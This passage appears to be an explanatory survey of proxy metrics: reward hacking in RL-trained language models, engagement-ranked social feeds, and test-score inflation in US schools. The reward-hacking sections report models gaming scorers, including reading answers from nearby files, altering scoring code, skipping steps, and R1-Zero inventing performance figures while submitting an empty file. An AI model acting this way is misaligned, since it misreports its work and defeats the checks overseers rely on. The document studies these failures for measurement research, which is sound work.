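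Researchers who want to monitor one training run, rather than fit curves to many, use other indices. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, calculate two of them for a model they trained to sound like a lawyer. Their proxy is a formula rather than a learned reward model. It is a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the response (0.3), each in baseline SDs. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The true reward, which played no part in the training, was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

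As intended, training on the proxy raised average response length from 107 words to 193 and increased citations about tenfold. But the share of questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because it gave answers in the required format only 10.9% of the time, down from 90% before training.

The first index is a rolling correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the latest 128 responses. Sahoo and Shenk expect a value near 1 when the proxy works and near 0 or below when it doesn't. At the end of training it was −0.020. With 128 independent responses, random error alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.09, so −0.020 is indistinguishable from zero. Sahoo and Shenk don't read it as a negative relationship.

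The second is the regret gap. With $P$ for the smoothed proxy reward and $R$ for the smoothed true reward, it is

$$(P_t - P_0) - a(R_t - R_0)$$

The constant $a$ converts true reward into proxy units. It is the slope of a line that predicts the proxy reward from the true reward during the first 10% of training, when Sahoo and Shenk assume the two move together. A gap of zero means the proxy has gained only as much as the true reward predicts. The gap was 1.097 proxy units at the end of training, after reaching values near 2 earlier.

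The final values of the regret gap and the correlation both indicate that the proxy does not track correctness, but only the regret gap indicates that the failure got worse. The regret gap rose during the run, while the correlation stayed near zero throughout. The correlation index is normally measured as a change from the baseline, which here is about zero. A correlation near zero at the start would also mean that this proxy was never a correlated proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

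The disagreement arises because the regret gap depends on the proxy's steady climb, from about −0.5 to 1.7, and the correlation leaves that climb out. The run produced about 15,000 responses, and a window of 128 covers only four training steps. Within each window, the correlation measures whether responses with more citations also tend to have right answers. It subtracts the window's average, so the climb doesn't affect it.

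The regret gap assumes that the two rewards initially move together, which looks wrong for this run. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, all within the calibration period, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. If the true reward fell with accuracy, the slope could be negative, and a later fall in the true reward would then make the gap smaller. The gap is also in proxy units, so Wahi's caution about comparing gaps without a common scale applies.

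Neither index reflects most of the fall in accuracy, because of how the true reward scores a missing answer. Before training, the model got 50% of questions right, got 40% wrong and left 10% unanswered, for an average true reward of +0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right, got 3.7% wrong and left the rest unanswered, for an average of about +0.03. The true reward, used here as the reference, therefore hardly changed, although the model had become almost useless to anyone who wanted an answer. With accuracy as the reference, the loss would have been 43 percentage points.

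All of these results come from one run of one model. Sahoo and Shenk also can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room. They capped responses at 256 tokens (word fragments), and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so the cap could have cut off the answer.

### The share of runs that exploit the scorer

The third index counts episodes and does not require an average reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, cites rates of 0.6% and 13.9% for two DeepSeek models. The figures come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching server logs, speeding up a program and training a small prediction model. Each model worked in a sandbox with a command line and could read the files around the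 task.

DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The two models share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to produce R1-Zero, but trained V3 mostly to imitate examples. Thaman treats the gap as strong evidence about the two training procedures as a whole, not as a test that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

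An exploit rate depends on what counts as an exploit. Thaman's software searches the log of each run for six kinds of event:

- reading answers from files next to the task
- altering the scoring code
- skipping required steps or faking their output
- exploiting the way the scorer reads answers, or optimising a measure that isn't the real objective
- tailoring the work to visible tests
- trying to crash the evaluation

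One event is enough to flag a run, provided the behaviour plausibly targets the score. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with the software on three, all of which involved listing a folder without using its contents. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

A different rule for what counts as an exploit could greatly change the comparison. In one of Thaman's examples, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log, but copied them from a file that already contained them. The run counts as an exploit even though the answer was correct. In another, R1-Zero invented the performance figures for a prediction model and submitted an empty file in place of the model. Someone who cares only whether the task got done would excuse the first run and condemn the second. Reading answers from nearby files is the only dominant category that Thaman lists for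 V3, whereas R1-Zero mostly skipped steps and tampered with the scoring. Under a rule that excused such reading, V3's rate could fall close to zero while R1-Zero's might hardly change. The ratio between them, now about 23, would then be much larger.

The legal model would be even harder to classify. It optimised a measure that wasn't the real objective, which a broad reading of the fourth category covers, but it didn't break into anything or alter any files. Its exploit rate after training could be near 0% or near 100%, depending on how broadly one reads that category.

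ImpossibleBench, which Thaman contrasts with this benchmark, makes the judgement easier by setting coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any pass is an exploit. Both benchmarks report percentages, but ImpossibleBench measures how often models exploit tasks when honest work is bound to fail, while Thaman's measures how often they take shortcuts when honest work could succeed.

The rate also changes with the tasks. Thaman made harder versions, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat.

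| Tasks | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6% | 13.9% | 13.3 points | 23 |
| Hard | 3.9% | 22.3% | 18.4 points | 5.7 |

R1-Zero is worse in both rows. On the harder tasks, the difference between the models grows but the ratio shrinks to a quarter, so how much worse it is depends on whether we use the difference or the ratio.

Thaman also closed many loopholes, for example by moving the scoring outside the sandbox and hiding unnecessary files. The average exploit rate across all models and tasks fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but the share of tasks the models completed correctly stayed at about 83%. The exploit rate can therefore change a lot while the reference objective barely changes. The opposite happened in the legal study, if one uses accuracy as the reference.

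Ulurmak and Kurban ask anyone reporting an exploit rate to state the rule for judging exploits, the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. They avoid comparing numbers across papers when differences in procedure change what the numbers measure. When they cite the two DeepSeek rates, they note that the rates hold under that benchmark's protocol.

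### Why one reading cannot rank two systems

Even if two research teams agreed on the index, the gold model and the optimisation method, a single measurement of each system could put them in the wrong order. The best-of-n curve makes this easy to work out. Its peak is at $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and completing the square gives

$$d(\alpha - \beta d) = \beta d^{*2} - \beta(d-d^*)^2$$

The first term on the right is the gold score at the peak, so the drop past the peak is $\beta(d - d^*)^2$. Suppose system A has a β of 0.05 and peaks at $d^* = 4$, and system B has a β of 0.2 and peaks at $d^* = 8$. The gold scores below are relative to the starting model's score.

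| Pressure $d$ | Drop from peak, A | Drop from peak, B | Gold score, A | Gold score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | −0.45 | 12.6 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −2.4 | 9.6 |
| 16 | 7.2 | 12.8 | −6.4 | 0 |

At a pressure of 9, A has the larger drop, because it peaked at a much lower pressure and B has only just peaked. At 12 the drops are equal, and at 16 B's is nearly twice as large as A's. Each reading is accurate, and both systems are under the same pressure each time. The order reverses because A starts to fall earlier but B falls faster.

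At a pressure of 16, B's gold score has dropped more than A's, but only to its starting level, while A's is 6.4 SDs below where it started. A's proxy therefore failed worse if the comparison is with the starting model, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Dividing each drop by the gain at the peak does produce a stable order. The result is $(d/d^* - 1)^2$, which is larger for A at every pressure beyond 8. But β cancels, so this version measures only how far past its peak each system has gone, not how much reward it lost in SDs.

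The pressures in this example are far larger than best-of-n sampling could reach, since a $d$ of 9 would take more than $10^{35}$ responses per prompt. The reversal doesn't depend on such large pressures. If every pressure is divided by 5 and the values of β stay the same, every drop becomes 25 times smaller and the order doesn't change. The two contradictory readings are then at pressures of 1.8 and 3.2, which correspond to batches of about 70 and about 76,000 responses, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000.

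## Social media ranking: engagement against what users say they want

Researchers who study language models can score every response with a larger reward model. Social media researchers have nothing similar, because only users know whether a post was worth their time. Users rarely report this, so platforms track what they do instead.

A platform such as X, formerly Twitter, has far more posts available than any user will read. For each candidate post $i$, it predicts the probability $p_{ik}$ that this user will respond in each of several ways $k$, such as liking the post, replying to it or lingering on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight $w_k$, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top:

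$$\text{score}_i = \sum_k w_k\, p_{ik}$$

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) notes that Twitter's formula used ten such predictions in April 2023. The weights can matter as much as the predictions. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.127. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.29, so it ranks higher even though the user is five times as likely to like the first post.

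No large platform ranks by this sum alone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven platforms. It reports that the full formula often has hundreds of further terms, including penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. In Lawfare, people who have worked in and studied large platforms also argue that focusing only on engagement misses the complexity of these systems. Below, "engagement ranking" means ranking a real feed mainly by predicted engagement.

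Engagement is a proxy both for showing users what interests them and for getting them to come back. Platforms use it for the first goal because it is easy to measure, as Epstein told Stanford University (2026). On the second, Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by engagement* that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally sacrifice substantial engagement for it. A survey is a suitable reference objective for the first goal, and a count of returning users is suitable for the second.

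### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants could take part once in each of four short waves, and they completed the study 1,730 times in total. Each time, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the participant. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, in reverse-chronological order. Participants then rated both sets in a random order, without labels showing which feed each tweet came from.

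For every tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, and the researchers scored "No" as −1, "Indifferent" as 0 and "Yes" as 1. Participants also rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the tweet made them feel, from "Not at all" to "Extremely". If they judged a tweet to be political, they recorded whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right, and whether its author expressed hostility towards the side opposite to the tweet's own leaning. A hostile tweet could therefore be attacking either the reader's opponents or the reader's own side.

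The table shows the effect of engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of feed had no effect.

| Reference objective | Effect in SDs | p-value | Engagement ranking looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 | 0.023 | Slightly better |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 | 0.005 | Worse |
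| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | <0.001 | Better |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | <0.001 | Worse |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 | <0.001 | Worse |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 | 0.003 | Worse |
| Feeling towards the other political side | −0.17 | <0.001 | Worse |
| Hostility across political lines in the tweets | +0.24 | <0.001 | Worse |

Rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the p-values, are 0.01 to 0.12 SD for the preference across all tweets and −0.31 to −0.05 SD for political tweets. For the effects with p-values below 0.001, the margin of error calculated this way is at most about half the effect.

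The same people judged the same feed on the same day, and whether it succeeded or failed depended on the question. The result differs even between the first two rows, which use the same question but count different tweets. If the chronological feed is the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, Twitter's ranking scores above it for tweets in general and below it for political ones.

Readers still wanted most of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, though the share fell from 60% to 56%. The share they did not want rose from 16% to 22%.

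Some of the difference may have little to do with engagement. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, wrote 1,387 of the tweets in the engagement feeds, about 8% of the total, compared with 151 in the chronological feeds. The news site Platformer alleged during the study that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. The chronological feed is also biased, because it favours accounts that post often, especially news outlets, and because Twitter's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed.

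Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than a national sample of Twitter users. But a separate study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

### Whose standard deviation

Milli and colleagues explain in the supplement to their 2023 preprint that they first averaged each participant's answers over that person's chronological tweets. The divisor is the SD of these averages across participants, so it measures how much people differ from one another under the baseline feed, not how much one person's answers vary from tweet to tweet. For the preference and emotion questions, effects on political tweets and on all tweets have the same divisor, which keeps the first two rows of the table comparable.

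For the preference question, this SD is about 0.36 on the scale from −1 to 1. The SD of single answers was about 0.72, twice as large, because most people want some tweets and not others. Dividing by the larger SD would turn −0.18 into −0.09, even though users' answers would be the same. The moment-to-moment SD in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee is more like the larger SD than the smaller one, which Milli and colleagues used.

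The standard deviation used as the divisor for hostility is harder to interpret because the researchers scored every non-political tweet as zero. About 30% of timelines contained no political tweets, so the divisor partly reflects how much politics people follow. Among political tweets alone, the share expressing hostility rose from 37% to 44%.

The audit measured how the references changed but not how much more the participants engaged, so it supplies only half of a standardised gap. Evidence about engagement comes from other experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. That figure is a percentage and covers different people over a different period, so it can't be combined with an effect of 0.06 SD to produce a gap.

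Range normalisation is closer to being possible. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by the participant's own answers and kept the top ten. This "stated preference" feed scored 1.1 SDs above the chronological one, so Twitter's ranking achieved about 6% of the improvement available from those tweets. Both gains are divided by the same SD, so it cancels out of the percentage. But the percentage depends on the pool of tweets, half of which came from the engagement ranking, whereas the platform could choose from far more posts. The re-ranked feed also has an unfair advantage, because the same answers were used to select its tweets and to score them.

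### A correlation with users' values

Epstein and colleagues used a different reference and a different kind of index. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and asked them about 19 personal values, such as tradition and caring, from a list developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model then judged which values each post expressed. The researchers ranked the values by their importance to each person and compared this ranking with two others.

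The first ranked the values by how often they appeared in posts from accounts the person followed. The average correlation was 0.302 (95% confidence interval 0.284 to 0.320), so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The second ranked the values by how strongly the algorithm promoted posts that expressed them, and the average correlation was −0.150 (−0.169 to −0.132).

The difference of 0.45 between the two correlations does not measure a loss, because the first describes a set of posts and the second describes how the algorithm changes that set. An algorithm can make a feed match a user's values less and still leave her with one that mostly matches them.

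The misalignment was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.056 among Republicans and −0.070 among Democrats. People sometimes reply to argue, and X's formula weights those replies heavily. But the engagement data come from only 149 participants, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

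### Retention as the reference

Engagement ranking does better when judged by whether people come back. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for long periods, and that these users had substantially lower retention and spent less time on the platform, effects that lasted months or years. Most of the public figures are for time spent rather than retention. In experiments in 2020, a semi-chronological feed reduced average time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

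These experiments compare a chronological feed with the platform's full formula, including its quality terms. To see what engagement does without as much restraint, it helps to look at what happened when platforms changed those terms:

- Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group of users. After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts than other users. After two years, their overall activity was lower.
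- YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

The effect changed sign in both experiments, so stopping at three or four weeks would have led to the wrong conclusion about the long run. The Facebook results look like the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in language models. Moving from a chronological feed to the full formula increases use, while pursuing engagement with fewer restraints eventually reduces it. But the Facebook curve has only three points, from separate experiments that measured activity differently, so it can't be used to tell where use peaks or how far it would fall.

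Different kinds of engagement also predict retention differently. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in use among people who rarely visited a platform. About 4% of these users had such an increase. Once the researchers controlled for how many posts a user had seen, several shallow signals reversed sign as predictors, while saving posts and engaging deeply with varied content remained positive predictors.

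Such data can mislead, because keen users click more and return more even if extra clicks do nothing to bring anyone back. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a platform's past experiments instead. If the changes that raised clicks also tended to raise the long-term outcome, clicks are a good proxy for deciding on the next change. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) builds on this approach by giving the proxy more weight in a decision when experiments' effects on it have more closely tracked their effects on the long-term outcome, such as retention. This is close to the correlation family of indices, but the unit of observation is an experiment rather than a person or a post.

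Longer experiments can also use surveys. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month study that used weekly questionnaires to compare an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that reduced the influence of extreme users. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. Someone who used toxicity as the reference would therefore have reason to object to the other two feeds, but someone who used enjoyment would have little.

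Changes in ranking have little effect on broad attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues report that they typically move measures such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Milli and colleagues found a larger effect on Twitter, where users' feelings about the other political side fell by 0.17 SD. The two results don't contradict each other, because Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet as people read it, so their SD measures the spread of momentary reactions, while the long experiments use the spread of settled attitudes. Small effects in the long experiments also don't show that ranking is harmless, because these experiments can't detect how ranking influences what everyone else posts.

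### Behaviour or survey answers

All of these verdicts depend on whether people's behaviour or their answers are a better guide to what they want.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) makes the case against inferring users' preferences from their behaviour. It models a platform that wants to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they want.

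Engagement can rise while a user benefits less. Suppose opening an app is worth 10 units to someone because she catches up with her friends, and each post she reads takes time she values at 1 unit. If she reads five posts, she is 5 units better off. The platform then makes its posts harder to resist, so she reads nine and her net benefit falls to 1 unit. When she reaches 11 posts, opening the app leaves her worse off, and she deletes it. The platform sees engagement rise from five posts to nine to 11 before it drops to zero.

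In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement likewise climbs steadily until users suddenly quit. More engagement can also make users happier, depending on how the content changes, and the two cases can look identical in the platform's data. Retention gives no early warning either, since the woman in the example kept coming back until the day she left. Some evidence suggests that people engage with what they dislike. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they don't like them.

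Many economists would still trust behaviour over survey answers. Reading a post takes time that the user could have spent on something else, while ticking "No" in a survey takes almost no effort. Answers may fail to predict what people do, and participants may tell researchers what they think they should say, for example by denying that they enjoy angry political posts.

The platforms' own experience with surveys adds to these doubts. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers, and that people rarely choose anything below 4 on five-point scales. Platforms can also choose questions strategically. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey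 could not independently confirm those measures. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

The Twitter audit provides a partial test of whether people were just giving respectable answers, since people doing so should have rejected hostile tweets whoever the target was. In the feed built from their stated preferences, 33% of political tweets attacked the reader's opponents, almost the same as the 34% in the engagement feed. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from having fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. This makes it less likely that embarrassment explains the low ratings for political tweets, though people may not be embarrassed about disliking their opponents.

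It also means that giving users what they say they want would do little to reduce attacks on their opponents. Milli and colleagues tried a second version that ranked less hostile tweets higher when ratings were tied. It satisfied the stated preferences equally well, and attacks on the reader's opponents fell to 17% of political tweets. Two feeds can therefore score the same on stated preference while one contains twice as much of this hostility.

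## School tests: gains on the rewarded test against gains on an audit test

American states test nearly all public-school students in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and use the results to judge schools. The goal is for students to master these subjects, and the state test is the proxy. Researchers can check it against a second test of the same subjects that has few consequences for schools. Education is an easier case than social media because the proxy and the reference are both test scores.

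### How scores become inflated

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) uses "score inflation" to mean a rise in scores that exceeds students' real improvement in the subject. Scores can inflate without cheating because a test covers only a sample of what students should know.

In their framework, every skill has two weights. Its test weight is how much the score changes with performance on that skill. Its inference weight is how much the skill matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Suppose a mathematics course has four topics, each with an inference weight of 0.25, and the state test covers only two of them, each with a test weight of 0.5. Teachers move lesson time from the untested topics to the tested ones, and students gain 10 points on each tested topic and lose 4 on each untested one. The test score rises by 10 points, but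 mastery of the whole course rises by only 3. Koretz and Béguin call this reallocation. The scores on the two tested topics are accurate, and the error comes from treating them as representative of all four.

Coaching here means teaching details of the test that don't matter to the subject. A preparation book for a Massachusetts test pointed out that questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, and told students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who does this can answer correctly without knowing how to apply the theorem, so even the score on the tested topic is misleading.

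When little depends on a test, students who do well on one topic usually do well on the others, so a small sample of topics represents the rest. High stakes weaken that link because students can improve on the tested topics without improving on the others. The correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking can weaken in the same way.

### The audit test

Nobody can write down all the inference weights for a school subject, so researchers compare the state test with an audit test, which covers similar material but has lower stakes. In the United States, the audit test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme. A national panel decides what the NAEP covers, so it doesn't follow any one state's curriculum. Each student answers only a sample of the questions, which lets the whole test cover far more material than one student could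 finish. In each state, about 1,750 students in about 100 schools take the NAEP for each subject and grade.

The index is the standardised gap: the gain on the state test minus the gain on NAEP, each in SDs of student scores.

### Texas and Kentucky in the 1990s

The best-known gains of the decade were on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), which students had to pass to graduate from high school and which affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders gained 0.31 SD in reading on TAAS and 0.13 SD on NAEP, a difference of 0.18 and a ratio of 2.4. Students of colour gained 0.15 SD on NAEP, and the group with the largest TAAS gain improved by 0.49 SD on that test, a difference of 0.34 and a ratio of 3.3.

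Gains in mathematics were also much larger on TAAS than on NAEP, but the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS figures cover 1994 to 1998, so any ratio between them mixes two periods. Klein and colleagues say only that the TAAS gains were several times greater in all their analyses.

The two tests even showed opposite trends in the reading gap between white and Black fourth graders. On NAEP, the average score of white students in 1998 was a full SD above that of Black students, and the gap had grown slightly since 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast.

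Texas students did improve on NAEP, but they clearly outpaced the rest of the country only in fourth-grade mathematics. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition this isn't reward hacking, because the reference, NAEP, rose, and the proxy, TAAS, exaggerated the improvement. But they wrote the definition for a policy whose starting point is known, and nobody knows how Texas students would have scored on NAEP without TAAS.

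Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took TAAS. The correlations between TAAS scores and scores on the other tests depended on whether the researchers compared students or schools.

| Pair of tests | Correlation among students | Correlation among school averages |
|---|---|---|
| TAAS mathematics and another mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
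| TAAS mathematics and a written science test | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| The other mathematics test and the written science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Averaging over a school removes much of the random error in individual scores, so correlations normally rise, as in the bottom row, but with TAAS they fell to about zero. Someone who used correlation as the index could call TAAS a middling proxy for individual students and a useless one for schools, which were what the state was judging. But the sample was only 20 schools, all in one part of Texas, and chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.2 in a sample that small. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from it. The figures also include no correlation from before the test had stakes, so they can't show that the proxy got worse.

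Kentucky's test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), was very different and relied on open-ended questions. In 1995 a panel commissioned by the state legislature concluded that KIRIS was "seriously flawed" and too unreliable for deciding which schools should get cash rewards or state supervision (Harp, 1995). The panel's report, by Hambleton and colleagues, found a gain of about three-quarters of an SD on KIRIS and no gain on NAEP. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Koretz and Barron put the KIRIS gains at about four times those on NAEP.

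Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

### Why the ratio breaks down

People often describe these findings as ratios. The advantage of a ratio is that the unit cancels if both gains are in the same unit. But the denominator is the audit gain, which is often close to zero. In one Kentucky case there was no NAEP gain, so the ratio is undefined even though the difference between the two gains is 0.75 SD.

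Random error in the audit gain can also distort the ratio of the rewarded-test gain to the audit gain. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, with a standard error of 2.1, according to Lauress Wise, who analysed the result for the federal government. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 10.0 points. A ratio calculated from 5.9 should be 3.3 times as large if the true gain was at the bottom of that interval, and about 0.6 times as large if it was at the top.

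The averages in the next table come from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a much larger comparison of state tests with NAEP. The changes are in student SDs, and the ratios are calculated from the rounded averages.

| Period | Change on NAEP | Change on state tests | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | +0.038 | +0.094 | 0.056 | 2.5 |
| 2011–13 | +0.045 | +0.043 | −0.001 | 0.96 |
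| 2013–15 | −0.001 | +0.084 | 0.085 | −84 |
| 2015–17 | −0.007 | +0.033 | 0.040 | −4.7 |
| 2017–19 | −0.018 | +0.038 | 0.055 | −2.1 |
| 2022–24 | −0.002 | +0.050 | 0.052 | −25 |

The difference is almost the same in 2009–11 and 2017–19, but the ratio changes from 2.5 to −2.1. The ratio of −84 is very imprecise because the NAEP change is rounded to three decimal places, so the true value could be anywhere from about −56 to −168. Negative ratios are also hard to rank. NAEP scores fell further in 2017–19 than in 2022–24 and the difference was slightly larger, but the ratio is much closer to zero.

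The ratios "four times the NAEP gain" in Kentucky and "several times" in Texas don't show which state had more inflation. A small inflated gain can have the same ratio to a tiny real gain as a huge inflated gain has to a large real gain.

### State tests and NAEP since 2009

The comparison by reardon and colleagues covers all 50 states and Washington, DC, in reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. This gives 204 possible combinations of state, subject and grade in each period between two NAEP tests. A trend is usable only if the state kept the same test scale and cut-off scores throughout, and many did not. In 2013–15, when many states were adopting new tests, only 17% of the scales stayed comparable. The 0.085 gap for that period is therefore based on 26 pairs of trends.

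The researchers searched state documents for test changes. They also rechecked cases where the two trends differed by more than 0.15 SD, since an unrecorded change of test could explain the difference. To avoid finding changes just because they expected to, they mixed in cases with differences below 0.05 SD and reviewed them all without knowing which were which. They found a few real changes of test, all in the cases with large differences.

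They estimated each state's average score from the number of students in each proficiency category, then divided the two-year change in that average by the SD of student scores in the first year. They excluded 2019–22 from the main estimates because it lasted three years and included the pandemic. That left 628 pairs of trends since 2009, 327 of them since 2015.

An observed trend contains random error, and the model separates this error from real differences between states. Write $\delta_N$ for a state's true two-year change on NAEP and $\delta_T$ for its true change on the state test. What researchers observe is

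$$d_N = \delta_N + e_N \qquad d_T = \delta_T + e_T$$

The errors $e_N$ and $e_T$ average zero and are independent of the true changes and of each other. The model takes the size of the errors as known, mainly from the number of students tested, and estimates the rest:

- The bias is the average of $\delta_T$ minus the average of $\delta_N$.
- The reliability of a trend is the variance of the true changes across states divided by the variance of the observed ones.
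- The true correlation is the covariance of $\delta_N$ and $\delta_T$ divided by the product of their SDs.

The bias is the same measure as the standardised gap. It was 0.045 SD per two years since 2009 and 0.049 SD since 2015, with larger gains on state tests than on the audit test. Earlier studies of selected states had found about 0.08 SD.

States' NAEP trends had a reliability of 0.49 since 2009 and 0.38 since 2015, so more than half of the variation in them was random error. The samples are modest, and states' true trends differ so little that even a small error is large by comparison. The SD of the true trends was about 0.032, while the typical error in a single state's trend was 0.046. The low reliability therefore doesn't mean that NAEP is a poor test. Random error affects the average gap much less, because the errors largely cancel over hundreds of pairs.

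Random error also makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one, which was 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015. Multiplying 0.61 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, 0.38 and 0.99, gives about 0.37, which is roughly the correlation someone would find between the observed trends.

### Two ranges for the same correlation

The abstract of *Two Watches* gives the true correlation as about 0.47 or 0.61, depending on the period, while the introduction gives it as between 0.6 and 0.9. These estimates are based on different assumptions about error in the state tests.

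The first range assumes that the model includes all the error in the state test results. Nearly every student takes the state test, so there is almost no sampling error, which is why the reliability is 0.99. But states use new questions each year and repeat some old ones to keep the scale constant. If the repeated questions happen to suit this year's students, the state's average shifts, however many students take the test. This is called linking error. Sorting students into a few proficiency categories also adds some error.

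State technical reports don't give the size of the linking error, so Reardon and colleagues used an estimate from an earlier study, which implies a variance of 0.002 to 0.004 over two years. They added increasing amounts of error variance to the model for the period since 2015.

| Added error variance | Reliability of state trends | True correlation | Gap (student SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.049 |
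| 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.048 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.048 |
| 0.004 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.048 |

The data fix the total variance in observed state trends, so if more of it is error, the true variance falls from about 0.0075 to 0.0037. The covariance with NAEP stays the same, because independent errors don't contribute to it. Dividing that covariance by a smaller SD produces a higher correlation.

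The introduction's range therefore covers only the period since 2015, from no added error to the largest amount. It omits the 0.47 for the longer period, which the same adjustment would raise to about two-thirds.

The last two columns matter most for choosing an index. An assumption that nobody can currently check raises the correlation from moderate to strong but barely changes the gap.

### How large is 0.05 SD?

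The gap is small in student SDs. At 0.049, it would move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. It is much larger relative to the variation in states' trends. The same paper gives the variance of states' true NAEP trends since 2015 as 0.00101, which makes their SD 0.0318 and the gap 1.54 of those SDs (0.049 / 0.0318).

| Unit for the gap | Since 2009 | Since 2015 |
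|---|---|---|
| SDs of student scores | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| SDs of states' true trends on their own tests | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SDs of states' true trends on NAEP | 1.26 | 1.54 |

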